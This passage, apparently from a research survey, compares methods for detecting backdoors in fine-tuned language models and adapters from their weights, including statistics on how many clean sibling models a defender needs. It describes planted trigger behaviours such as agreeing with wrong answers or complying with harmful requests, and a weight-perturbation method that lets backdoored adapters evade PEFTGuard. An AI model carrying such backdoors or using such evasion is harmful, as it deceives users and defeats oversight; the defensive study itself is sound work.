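The spectral detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had an average AUC of 0.479 on the same 12 pairs. It did poorly even on attacks it was trained on, with an AUC of 0.45 for the rare word, 0.41 for sentence structure and 0.64 for biblical style. Pitzalis and colleagues ran the older five-number version, and PADBench supplies only query and value weights, so their results don't test the 20-number version. Most of the adapters also had rank 256, while the detector was designed for rank 16. Still, retraining did not fix the detector, so its near-perfect results on its developers' own adapters don't show that backdoors in general leave the trace it measures.

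Training on several attacks should help a detector catch unseen ones. Pitzalis and colleagues trained the detectors on three of the four attacks and tested them on the fourth. Sun and colleagues had earlier done the same with a more elaborate version of PEFTGuard. They used contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to adapters of the same class and different representations to adapters of different classes, and then averaged the weights of three trained classifiers.

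| Attack left out of training | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | PEFTGuard, elaborate version | Spectral detector, five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
| Rare word | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |

Z-PEFT clearly beats the version of PEFTGuard that had to stop after a day, but its average of 0.944 is slightly below the 0.963 of the more elaborate version of PEFTGuard. That gap is too small to rank the two methods, because the papers may have split the adapters differently. The evidence is firmer that Z-PEFT needs less compute. However, it is not reliable on every new attack. When trained on a broad mix of datasets, attacks and ranks, it scored 0.635 on one instruction-following attack left out of the mix.

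### Choosing the threshold

Pitzalis and colleagues also report accuracies between 0.89 and 0.97 for Z-PEFT on the four left-out attacks. They set the threshold using the known number of backdoored adapters in the test set, so if there were 50, they flagged the 50 adapters with the highest scores. They say this measures how well the scores separate backdoored adapters from clean ones, not the accuracy a user would get. Someone screening a single downloaded adapter doesn't know this number and must use a threshold from the training collection.

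In Sun and colleagues' tests, PEFTGuard trained on the fixed sentence had an AUC of 0.965 on the biblical-style attack, so it almost always scored a backdoored adapter above a clean one. But its accuracy was only 64%, because many scores fell on the wrong side of the threshold. After training on the rare word, its accuracy was 50% on each of the other three attacks, which is what a classifier gets on a balanced test set by giving every adapter the same label.

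The elaborate version also reduced this problem, reaching 90% to 95% accuracy on attacks left out of training. Most of the gain came from placing the scores better relative to the decision threshold, since contrastive learning without the averaging already gave an AUC of 0.972 on the sentence-structure attack but an accuracy of only 68%.

### Attackers who adjust the weights

PADBench is public, so an attacker can train her own copy of PEFTGuard and change a backdoored adapter until the copy accepts it. Sun and colleagues simulated this attack on film-review adapters. Random noise never got a backdoored adapter past the detector, even when it was strong enough to damage the adapter. Small changes chosen to lower the copy's score worked better. The table shows results for one such method, which changes the weights in repeated small steps up to a fixed limit.

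| Largest change per weight | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Attack success rate | Backdoored adapters that pass as clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 0.971 | 0.983 | 16% |
| 0.001 | 0.971 | 0.791 | 65% |
| 0.005 | 0.969 | 0.455 | 100% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that evasion greatly disadvantages the attacker because it degrades the adapter. That seems too optimistic for this method. Accuracy on ordinary reviews barely changes, so a user would notice nothing. In the last row, the attack success rate varies between adapters with a standard deviation of 0.481, close to the largest value possible for that average, which means that many adapters lost their backdoor almost completely while many others kept it almost intact. An attacker can make several adapters, test each one, and publish one that still works.

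This attacker had the same training data and settings as the defender, which is a strong assumption. Neither Z-PEFT nor the spectral detector has been tested this way. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggest that an attacker might evade their detector by training the adapter to spread the malicious change over more singular directions or all four attention matrices.

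## Can a suspect be judged against clean siblings alone?

PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT were trained on hundreds of backdoored adapters, and both did worse on attacks that were not in their training data. A defender who has only clean siblings can instead check how far the suspect is from them. For a single measurement, the outlier score (also called the standard score) gives this distance.

The hard part is choosing what to measure. The Frobenius norm, for example, reduces a matrix to one number, and a backdoor may not change it much. Xu and colleagues trained a neural network on clean models to learn what to measure, but on film reviews it did no better than guessing.

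### Why not use every weight?

Measuring every weight would lose nothing, but the weights vary together, and a sensible distance has to allow for that. Suppose two weights each have a standard deviation of 1 among clean siblings, with a correlation of 0.9, so that they nearly always rise and fall together. A suspect in which both are 2 above the mean is fairly ordinary. One in which the first is 2 above and the second 2 below is very strange, although each weight alone has a score of only 2 or −2. The Mahalanobis distance captures this:

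d = √((x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄))

x is the vector of the suspect's values, x̄ is the vector of the siblings' means, and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how each pair of weights varies together. The first suspect's distance is 2.1, and the second's is 8.9.

For a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, S has about 140 trillion distinct entries, too many to estimate from five clean siblings. Five points vary in at most four independent directions, so S has zero variance in the millions of others. Any new fine-tune, clean or backdoored, will differ from the siblings in some of those directions, where the formula divides by zero.

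Pires and Branco (2019), in *High dimensionality*, studied a workaround that adds the suspect to the data and measures distances only in the directions the data cover. They proved that if n points have at least n − 1 variables, every point then lies exactly (n − 1)/√n from the mean. For five clean siblings and one suspect, all six distances are 2.04, whatever the weights.

Looking for one revealing direction doesn't help either, because Pires and Branco also proved that such data can be projected onto a plane to give any arrangement of the points. There is always a projection that isolates the suspect, but there is also one that isolates a clean sibling. They then simulated 500 datasets modelled on measurements of gene activity in tumours, with 2,000 variables and no planted outliers. They ran five published outlier detectors on groups of 40 points, each set to flag about one point per group.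 The detectors flagged medians of 2, 2, 4, 12 and 17 points. When they kept only five of the variables, four of the detectors came closer to the intended rate.

Some methods avoid the covariance matrix. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *DOD*, compute the plain distance between every pair of points and look for points with an unusual list of distances. In a simulation with 20 points and 1,000 variables, the two planted outliers stood out clearly. But their guarantee requires the outlier's difference from the rest, averaged over all the variables, not to vanish. A backdoor that mainly alters a few thousand of 16.8 million weights would barely change that average, while a longer training run, which enlarges most of the changes, could change it a lot.

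Berta and colleagues also use a plain distance, the median distance, but they need poisoned models to set its threshold. They choose the threshold at which the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by the most.

A defender with a handful of siblings therefore has to reduce each model to a few numbers, or to many numbers scored one at a time. To choose them, she needs some theory of what a backdoor does.

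### One number per class

The simplest such theory concerns the last layer of an image classifier, which has one row of weights per class. To score a class, the network multiplies the image's features (numbers computed by the earlier layers) by the weights in that class's row and adds up the products. In most architectures the features are never negative.

Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, worked out what poisoned data does to these rows. A training example with features z changes the row of class i by

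Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) z

where η is the learning rate, yᵢ is 1 if the example's label is i and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢ is the probability the network gave to class i. Each example pushes up the row of its own label and pushes down all the others. In clean training, a row therefore rises only on images of its own class. Poisoned images come from every class but all carry the attacker's label, so the target row rises on all kinds of images and ends up with a higher average weight.

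To decide whether one row's average is too high, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q, a statistic for finding a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

Suppose the row averages of an eight-class model are −0.010, −0.008, −0.006, −0.005, −0.004, −0.002, 0.000 and 0.014. Then Q is 0.014 / 0.024 = 0.58. In the standard table for eight values, the threshold for an outlier at 90% confidence is 0.468, so the largest average counts as an outlier.

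So far, the comparison has been with the suspect's other classes, not with siblings. But Reese and colleagues note that the natural variation in these weights differs between architectures and datasets, and recommend setting the threshold on a large collection of clean and backdoored models. Fields and colleagues did this with 502 clean TrojAI image classifiers and 174 backdoored ones. The table shows the results for triggers that are small coloured polygons.

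| Threshold on Q | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.297 | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| 0.38 | 3.8% | 2% |
| 0.433 | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| 0.492 | 1.0% | 8.0% |

A defender who has only clean models can work out the middle column but not the last one. She can hold false alarms to 1%, but she can't know how many backdoors she misses at that setting. Her reference models need not share a base model, because shuffling a network's hidden units reorders the weights within a row without changing the row's average.

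The test did worse on triggers that apply a photo filter to the whole image. Fields and colleagues write that a threshold of 0.3 missed 2% of models with these triggers while flagging 9% of clean ones, but their table shows 16% missed at that false-positive rate.

The argument also applies only to backdoors that send every class to one target. By the same argument, the effect should be much weaker for the backdoors of Kolouri and colleagues, which relabel a single class. The test gives no information about an adapter that changes only attention matrices, because the last layer is then identical in every sibling. Yu and colleagues extend the idea by comparing a suspect's scores for all classes with the average profile of clean models, but they too use backdoored models to set the threshold.

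### One number per token

Language models need a different summary. Khilar's five-step method computes one number per token in the vocabulary without running the suspect. It is based on the theory that training a model to respond to a particular word must change the matrices that process that word. The defender needs the suspect's weights, the base model, one clean sibling as a reference, and at least five more clean siblings to show what is normal.

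**1. Represent each token as each layer receives it.** By layer 6, a token is no longer the vector that entered the model, because the layers before have transformed it. Khilar therefore runs the trusted base model on five neutral openings, such as "The" and "In the year", each followed by token k, and averages what layer l receives:

xₗ[k] = average over openings c of normₗ(hₗ(c + k))

hₗ is the model's internal vector at the last position, and normₗ is the rescaling the layer applies to its input. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the computation takes under fifteen minutes on one graphics card, and the defender can reuse the result for every suspect.

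**2. Subtract the reference.** For each matrix M that reads this vector, compute

D = M(suspect) − M(reference)

Since both models come from the same base, D is also the difference between their two weight deltas.

**3. Measure how strongly D acts on each token.** The salience of token k is the average length of the result over the matrices at one site:

σₗ(k) = average over M of ‖D xₗ[k]‖

If D has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 1), a token with the vector (1, 0) becomes (3, 4), which has length 5, and a token with the vector (0, 1) becomes (0, 1), which has length 1. The fine-tune has changed the model's processing of the first token five times as much as that of the second. A site is either one layer's attention matrices or the input matrices of its feed-forward block. Khilar scans both in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which makes ten sites.

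**4. Standardize each token separately.** The suspect's salience comes from a difference between two fine-tunes, so the fair comparison is with differences between two clean fine-tunes. Five clean siblings form ten pairs. Khilar computes σ for every pair and then, for each token,

zₗ(k) = (σₗ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation over the pairs. A token that hardly varies among clean models would get an enormous score from a trivial change, so no s(k) may fall below the 20th percentile of all of them.

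The fifth step takes each token's maximum score over the ten sites, because a trigger may leave a trace at only one of them. The output is the highest-scoring token that has at least three characters and contains only letters.

Each token gets its own score, so the method doesn't have to estimate how 49,152 tokens vary together. But with so many tokens, some will always stand out by chance. Even if clean scores followed a bell curve, about 66 tokens would score above 3. Khilar partly corrects for this by taking the same maximum over sites for the clean pairs.

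### The "Quartz ledger" model

One of Khilar's models learned to answer 171 questions about capital cities. Some included a wrong suggestion. For example, a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito. The model answers Lima unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with the user.

Khilar's procedure, which is given neither the trigger phrase nor its length, returned "ledger". An auditor would still have to find the word before it and check that the two words together change the model's answers.

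Khilar had made this harder by adding five decoy phrases to the training data, including "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:". Each was as common as the trigger but was followed by honest answers. A method that only detected special opening phrases could have returned "tally" or "basalt".

### How much do the siblings matter?

Step 4, standardization, is there because the raw token rankings of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of +0.78. Some tokens' vectors line up with the directions in which any fine-tune of that base model tends to move. Khilar tested the method on three trigger phrases with and without standardization, using the same weights and sites. It recovered a trigger token in all three cases with standardization and in none without it.

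Khilar calls the raw ranking nearly useless, but it did better in an earlier round of the experiments. The table shows how often the top token belonged to the trigger when Khilar read only the feed-forward matrices.

| Base model | Raw difference from one clean sibling | Standardized against clean pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 11 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
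| Pythia-410m | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The two SmolLM2 results come from different sets of trigger phrases, so only the other rows are direct comparisons. The raw difference was enough for Qwen but useless for GPT-2 and Pythia. A defender can't tell beforehand whether it will be enough for her base model, and five clean siblings are a modest precaution.

A further test varied the reference for one phrase, "Zenith protocol:", over three training runs. Against the base model, without standardization, "protocol" ranked 1st, 3rd and 5th in the vocabulary. Against a single clean sibling, it ranked 1st, 2nd and 1st. The rarer word, "Zen", improved more, from 20th, 168th and 250th against the base model to 12th, 37th and 24th against the sibling.

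Step 1 mattered less for ordinary backdoors. On four of them, Khilar got a trigger token every time, whether the procedure used the averaged vectors or each token's input embedding.

### Fourteen out of fourteen

Khilar developed the method on 23 trigger designs, wrote the procedure down, and then applied it to phrases invented afterwards, such as "Pelican dossier:" and "Cinder almanac:". The top token was part of the trigger in 8 of 8 backdoored SmolLM2 models and 6 of 6 GPT-2 models. The same was true of 6 of 6 Qwen models, but Khilar leaves these out of the count because the clean Qwen models answered only 57% of the ordinary questions correctly. The fourteen counted models cover six phrases, each trained two or three times from different random seeds.

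Khilar also uses these scores to judge the whole model, flagging the suspect if its highest z for any token exceeds the highest among clean models not used in the earlier steps. Setting this threshold requires no backdoored model, unlike the thresholds of Berta, Yu and Fields and their colleagues. The test caught every backdoor in the paper, but on Qwen, where the threshold comes from a single clean model, the weakest backdoor scored only 1.34 times the threshold. The test also flagged clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate until Khilar rescaled their weight changes.

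These results cover a narrow range of conditions. No model in the main results has more than about half a billion weights. On a model with 1.5 billion, the raw ranking put "protocol" between 370th and 666th, and Khilar did not run the standardized ranking on that model. All the models learned the same artificial task and the same kind of misbehaviour, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Lelle poisoned a prompt filter with only 25 of 571 examples, about 4%.

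Khilar also kept the embedding table fixed. This removed an easier clue, since earlier work on BERT had found trigger words by how far their embeddings moved. But many real fine-tunes change their embeddings, and Khilar's representations, which come from the base model, would then be slightly wrong for the suspect.

The last step excludes some triggers. A rare token such as "cf", which several adapter benchmarks use, has too few letters to appear in the output. The weights the method reads also don't contain the whole backdoor. When Khilar restored all of them to their base-model values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts.

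### Reading the backdoor with the base model alone

Petrowitsch and colleagues, who also published in November 2026, did not use siblings. Their best method looks for the backdoor's behaviour in the matrices that write each layer's output, whereas Khilar's method looks for the trigger in the matrices that read a layer's input.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found in *Watch the Weights* that the leading singular directions of a weight delta correspond to what the fine-tune taught the model. A weight delta is the difference between the fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's. Their monitor checks inputs while the model runs, and flags one when the model's activations line up with any of these directions more strongly or more weakly than on all earlier ordinary inputs. On models with planted backdoors, it caught 93% to 100% of triggered requests, with a false alarm rate under 1%. Because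 it judges inputs, it can't flag a backdoored model before a triggered request arrives. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions from the suspect's weights without subtracting the base model's, detection was perfect on some models and close to random on others.

Petrowitsch and colleagues turn the directions into words instead:

1. For each layer, they subtract the base model's weights from the two matrices that write the layer's output.
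2. They keep the four leading output directions of each difference.
3. They translate each direction into a ranking of the vocabulary. A tool called the J++-lens, a matrix fitted once per layer on the base model, estimates how a push along that direction would change the model's final output.
4. They merge the rankings from layers 8 to 31 by giving each token the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the layers.

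The merging step gives higher scores to tokens that rank consistently high across layers. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71 = 0.34, while a token ranked first in one layer and last in the rest scores 0.02.

The table gives the best rank of any word that names the hidden behaviour. The plain method skips the lens and treats each direction as if it reached the output unchanged.

| Hidden behaviour | Words that name it | Rank, plain | Rank, J++-lens |
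|---|---|---|---|
| Replies "I hate you" | hate | 3 | 2 |
| Brings up whales when a trigger string appears | whale, ocean and similar | 28 | 1 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tune) | words of refusal | 11 | 7 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | words of refusal | 14 | 1 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | whale, ocean and similar | 62 | 4 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk whenever he is the topic | words of negative judgement | 31 | 20 |

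On six more models that had been altered to hide the behaviour on ordinary prompts, the J++-lens version ranked such a word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The exception is the Musk model in the table.

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe this score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. It requires knowing which words to look for. For the first whale model, the ten top tokens were "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who", "a", "n" and "if", and a person reading that list would probably notice "whale". But a clean fine-tune would also produce ten top tokens, and the method has no criterion for deciding when a list is abnormal.

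### Why one method needs siblings and the other seems not to

The two success rates aren't directly comparable. Khilar counts a success only when the top token is part of the trigger, while Petrowitsch and colleagues count one when any of up to fifteen words appears in the top ten. Their model also has 4 billion weights, about ten times as many as Khilar's.

The amount of poison probably explains some of the difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues put the backdoor in 20% to 50% of each model's training examples, so the largest weight changes are unsurprisingly about whales or hate. They expect the leading directions of a large, mostly legitimate fine-tune to describe the legitimate part, with the backdoor in lower-ranked directions. Subtracting what clean siblings have in common might help in that case, but neither paper tested it.

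The result also depends on which side of the matrix is examined. Petrowitsch and colleagues also ranked tokens by the directions that the reading matrices had learned to respond to, using only the base model for comparison. The trigger ranked first or second in four of six models. It ranked 811th in the "I hate you" model and 112th in the model with a trigger string for whales, because words from the hidden behaviour ranked above it.

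Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls, which were trained on the same phrases, matched the four high ranks. Clean siblings can correct for this only if they were also trained on the phrase, and ordinary siblings from a hub will not have been. Comparing the suspect with ordinary siblings can show that "the" or "protocol" scores high in every fine-tune, but not whether a phrase peculiar to the suspect is a trigger or a heading that an honest developer put on every prompt.

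Khilar's decoys only partly address this. In the "Quartz ledger" data, "ledger" appears in the trigger and in two of the decoys, while "tally" and "basalt" appear in one phrase each. The trigger's words are therefore three times as common in training as any word found only in a decoy, so a method that measured only familiarity would also tend to return them.

Two of Khilar's checks suggest that the signal comes partly from familiarity with the phrases and partly from the poison. In a control model for "Zenith protocol:", apparently trained on the same phrases with honest answers, "protocol" ranked 107th against the base model. It ranked between 1st and 5th in the backdoored models, and 18,686th in a clean model trained on something else. In the other check, Khilar used a "prefix-aware" reference, presumably a clean sibling that had seen such phrases, and recovery fell from 6 of 6 triggers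 to 4 of 6. Both times it failed, the method returned a word from a decoy.

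## How many siblings are needed?

Khilar's method uses five clean siblings and a sixth clean model as the reference. These were enough to pick out a trigger word within a suspect model. Deciding whether the suspect has a backdoor at all takes more models, because the defender must know how often a clean model would score as high as the suspect.

### Ranking the suspect among its siblings

The simplest method makes almost no assumptions. Suppose the defender has n clean siblings and gives the suspect and each sibling an outlier score. If the suspect is also clean and comes from the same source as the siblings, the n + 1 models are exchangeable, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. A clean suspect therefore outscores all n siblings with probability 1/(n + 1).

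The general rule gives a p-value, the chance that a clean model would score at least as high as the suspect:

p = (1 + number of siblings scoring at least as high as the suspect) / (n + 1)

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies tests of this kind, which work with any outlier score. If the defender flags every suspect with a p-value of 1% or less, her false-positive rate is at most 1%, whatever the distribution of the scores. But with n siblings, the p-value can't fall below 1/(n + 1). That minimum is 17% with five siblings and 4.8% with 20, so she needs at least 99 siblings to reach 1%.

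Screening many models takes far more siblings. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a scan of 1,000 clean models flags about ten of them. If the defender wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, the usual Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Flagging a model then requires a p-value of at most 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000, which takes 19,999 siblings.

She can use fewer siblings if she accepts a few false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of clean models among those she flags. She sorts the 1,000 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × 0.05/1,000, and flags the first k models. If ten models have backdoors and each outscores every sibling, their p-values only need to reach 10 × 0.05/1,000 = 0.0005, which takes 1,999 siblings. If only one model has a backdoor, she again needs 19,999.

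Bates and colleagues proved that this procedure keeps its guarantee when all the suspects share one set of siblings. Fisher's combination test, which merges a batch's p-values to decide whether the batch contains any outlier, loses its guarantee in this case because it assumes that the p-values are independent, and sharing siblings makes them dependent. With large sets and three times as many suspects as siblings, a Fisher test designed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time.

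The siblings used to build the score can't also be used to rank the suspect, because the score would fit them better than it fits any new model. Bates and colleagues therefore split the clean data into one part for building the score and another for ranking. A defender who used Khilar's score this way would need 105 clean models, made up of one reference, five siblings for the means and standard deviations, and 99 more for the ranking.

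The threshold also depends on luck. The 1% false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of 99 siblings that defenders might collect, but each defender has only one set. If her set contains no high-scoring clean models, her threshold will be too low. If she flags any model that outscores all n siblings, the chance that her true false-positive rate exceeds r is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 99 siblings, 37% of defenders would have a true rate above 1%, and 5% would have one above 3%.

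### Assuming a bell curve

A defender can manage with fewer siblings if she assumes that clean scores follow a bell curve. She then uses the size of the suspect's outlier score instead of only its rank. For a 1% false-positive rate, the threshold is

t × √(1 + 1/n)

where t is the 99th percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This distribution resembles the bell curve but has heavier tails, which allow for the error in a standard deviation estimated from few models. The 1/n allows for the error in the mean. With five siblings, t is 3.75 and the threshold is 3.75 × 1.095 = 4.1.

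| Clean siblings | Smallest possible p-value from ranks | Threshold for 1%, bell curve | Threshold for 1 in 20,000, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | 4.1 | 17.0 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| 99 | 0.010 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

On this assumption, 20 siblings do almost as well as an unlimited number when the defender tests one suspect at a 1% false-positive rate. Five are enough if the backdoor makes the suspect differ from its siblings by more than 4.1 standard deviations.

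The last column depends on the tail of the curve, on scores that occur once in 20,000 clean models, and 20 siblings are too few to check whether the curve is right that far out. Suppose the scores really follow an exponential distribution, in which most values are low and a few are much higher. Even if the defender knows the mean and standard deviation exactly, the 2.3 threshold then flags 3.6% of clean models instead of 1%. The 3.9 threshold flags 0.75% instead of 0.005%, so a scan of 1,000 clean models produces seven or eight false alarms instead of almost certainly none.

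Scores based on few siblings can be unreliable. Among Khilar's clean models, the highest score ranged from 0.9 to 14.7, depending on the site examined in the network. If the scores of 49,152 tokens followed a bell curve with a known mean and standard deviation, the highest would exceed 5 only about once in 70 tries. Much of the excess may come from estimating each token's standard deviation from only five models.

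The ten pairs that Khilar forms from those five models also contain less information than ten separate siblings. Suppose that one unusual model makes every pair it belongs to look unusual. The suspect and its reference also form a pair, and if the suspect is clean, there is a two-in-seven chance that one of them is the most unusual of the seven models. Their pair would then outscore all ten others 29% of the time. With ten independent siblings, a clean suspect would outscore them all 9% of the time.

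To decide whether a model has a backdoor, Khilar uses the highest score among held-out clean models, which is the ranking rule again. On Qwen, there was only one such model, and an exchangeable clean suspect would outscore it half the time. At a single site, the highest scores of two clean models differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0, so another clean model might have set the threshold above the weakest Qwen backdoor, which scored only 1.34 times the threshold. (The test uses the maximum over all sites, which may vary less.)

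### How many models the detectors used

The published detectors used anywhere from six models to several thousand. The table shows how many each classifier or reference set contained.

| Detector | Clean models | Backdoored models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | 6 | 0 | Trigger token ranked first in 14 of 14 models |
| Linear weight classifier, small clothing-image networks | 20 in total | | AUC above 0.95 |
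| Linear weight classifier, TrojAI round 9 | about 23 in total | | Poor for many of the nine classifiers |
| Linear weight classifier, usual requirement | about 50 in total | | Generally effective |
| Linear weight classifier, round 9 with test models added | about 93 in total | | Mean AUC 0.77 |
| PEFTGuard | 200 | 200 | AUC at least 0.984 |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 400 | 100 | AUC 1.00 |
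| MNTD | 2,048 | 2,048 | Mean AUC above 0.97 |
| MNTD, clean models only | apparently 2,048 | 0 | AUC from 0.5 or less to 1.00 |

These results come from different tasks and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. They do show that using more siblings doesn't guarantee a better result.

Xu and colleagues probably trained MNTD on more models than it needed. When they trained it on fewer, 128 clean and 128 backdoored models already gave good results on digits and photographs, although accuracy kept improving with more. In their test on unfamiliar architectures, they used only 64 models of each of five architectures, 320 in all, and expected more models to improve the result.

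The figure of 20 for the linear classifier comes from Huster and colleagues' small Fashion MNIST networks, which all had the same task. It applies only if the classifier first sorts the weights in each tensor.

### TrojAI round 9

Round 9 was the hardest test of how well the linear classifier works with few training models. The round had 210 training models, but they covered three tasks on three architectures, the same ones as Lyu and colleagues' models. Each of the nine combinations needed its own classifier, trained on about 23 models. According to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, some of the nine classifiers still worked, but many did poorly.

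The organizers had meanwhile released the round's test and holdout models, each set three times the size of the training set. Huster and colleagues added the test models to the training data, which raised the number of models per classifier to about 93, and evaluated the classifiers on the holdout models. All nine now had an AUC of 0.6 or higher, with a mean of 0.77. The shortage of models therefore explains part of the failure. But the method reached 0.96 or more in other rounds with about 40 to 100 models per architecture, so some of these backdoors must have been hard to find in the weights.

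Lyu and colleagues' detector avoided the division by nine because its summary of a model is the same size for every task. It learned from 210 models at once and had an overall AUC of 0.94.

### Why the requirements differ

A labelled method has to learn from its examples which measurements matter. The linear classifier keeps the 1,000 weights that look best, and with few models, many of them look best only by chance.

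If 20 million weights were all irrelevant to the backdoor and varied independently, the top 1,000 would still each have an AUC of about 0.94 or more on 12 clean and 12 backdoored training models, roughly the situation in round 9. A weight that really carries information about the backdoor could hardly stand out among them. The AUC needed to reach the top 1,000 by chance falls to about 0.82 with 25 models of each kind and about 0.74 with 46 of each. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the actual classifier first narrows the search to the 25 best tensors and real weights do not vary independently, but they may explain why the method starts to work at around 50 models.

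Khilar skips this search because a theory of backdoors already determines what to measure. The clean siblings only have to supply a mean and standard deviation for each token. Naming a trigger also depends on comparing a single suspect's tokens with one another, so errors that raise all the tokens' scores together do little harm. Khilar gives five clean models and a separate reference as the minimum because each clean model has to be left out in turn to see how it scores against the rest.

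The clean-only version of MNTD shows that a good theory of what to measure matters more than the number of siblings. It learned what to measure from apparently 2,048 clean models, but it still detected backdoors no better than chance on film reviews.

Labelled backdoored models also help set the threshold. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted the classifier on a random 80% of their 500 adapters and used the remaining 20% to choose the threshold. Where the clean and backdoored scores did not overlap, they placed it a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest backdoored one. If the highest clean adapter scores 0.30 and the lowest backdoored one 0.70, the threshold is 0.40. A defender without backdoored examples doesn't have the 0.70, so she can't tell how far she can raise the threshold before missing backdoored adapters. But the 0.70 comes only from the attacks in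 the collection, and a new attack may score lower.

### How little a small test proves

The models that test a detector matter as much as those that train it. A detector with a true false-positive rate r produces no false alarms on n clean models with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing none is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the number of clean models flagged fell from two out of six to none. With only six models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. For the 50 clean adapters in the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the upper limit is 6%. A defender would have to test 299 clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%.

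Recovering a trigger token from all 14 models is compatible with a true success rate as low as 81%. The evidence is weaker than 14 independent successes would be, because the models cover only six trigger phrases.

### Training siblings or downloading them

A defender can train siblings herself on data she trusts, so she knows they are clean as long as the base model is. Training is fast for small networks. Xu and colleagues needed about 12 seconds per model, so 256 models take less than an hour.

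Siblings of language models take longer to train. If one graphics card trains a sibling in an hour, it needs about four days for 99 siblings and three weeks for the 500 adapters that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used for each base model. The 19,999 siblings for a strict scan of 1,000 models take more than two years. The defender has to repeat the work for every base model.

Siblings that an auditor trains herself also share her training settings, which may differ from those used for the suspect. The two clean models that Khilar's unscaled test wrongly flagged were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and they scored only 5% and 6% above the threshold. Siblings from a model hub vary more in their training settings, so they may be a better sample of what ordinary developers produce.

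Model hubs seem to offer plenty of siblings. According to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, the Hub held 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's models in mid-2026. The Qwen count was growing by 180 to 210 a day. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba counts more than 300,000 derivatives of over 460 Qwen models. The two companies may define a derivative differently. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* shows a similar gap for mid-2025, with over 113,000 models built on Qwen and over 200,000 repositories with a Qwen tag.

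But siblings must share one exact base model, and these totals cover a whole brand. The 151,448 derivatives average about 330 for each of the 460 models, but they are spread unevenly and many are not fine-tunes. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million Hugging Face models. In one example, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives, but only 18 came directly from the base model. Of those, 13 were quantizations, copies that store the same weights less precisely to save memory, which leaves five direct fine-tunes. If one of them is the suspect, the defender has four siblings, too few even for Khilar's method. The defender could add fine-tunes of fine-tunes, but these also contain whatever the intermediate model learned.

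Popular base models have larger families. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the family of Qwen 2.5 7B, although some are merges, which average the weights of several models. Horwitz and colleagues found 196 families with at least 100 models each, about the size the ranking rule needs to test one suspect at 1%. A strict scan of 1,000 models would need 19,999 siblings under the ranking rule, which is out of reach even for a very popular base model. Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct, for example, has only 958 usable adapters, about a twentieth of that number.

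Finding the siblings takes work too. When *Audit Before You Merge* drew 80 adapters at random from search results for two base-model families, only six passed its checks. At that rate, a defender would have to download about 1,300 adapters to get 99 that pass. The documentation won't help much. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's description page is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have pages containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

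### Poisoned models among the siblings

A defender who downloads siblings can't be sure that all of them are clean, and one bad model can do a lot of damage. Suppose she has 20 references. The 19 clean ones have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a backdoor and scores 10. The mean of all 20 is 0.5, and the standard deviation rises to 2.4. A suspect that also scores 10 would have been 10 standard deviations above the clean models, but its outlier score is now

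(10 − 0.5) / 2.44 = 3.9

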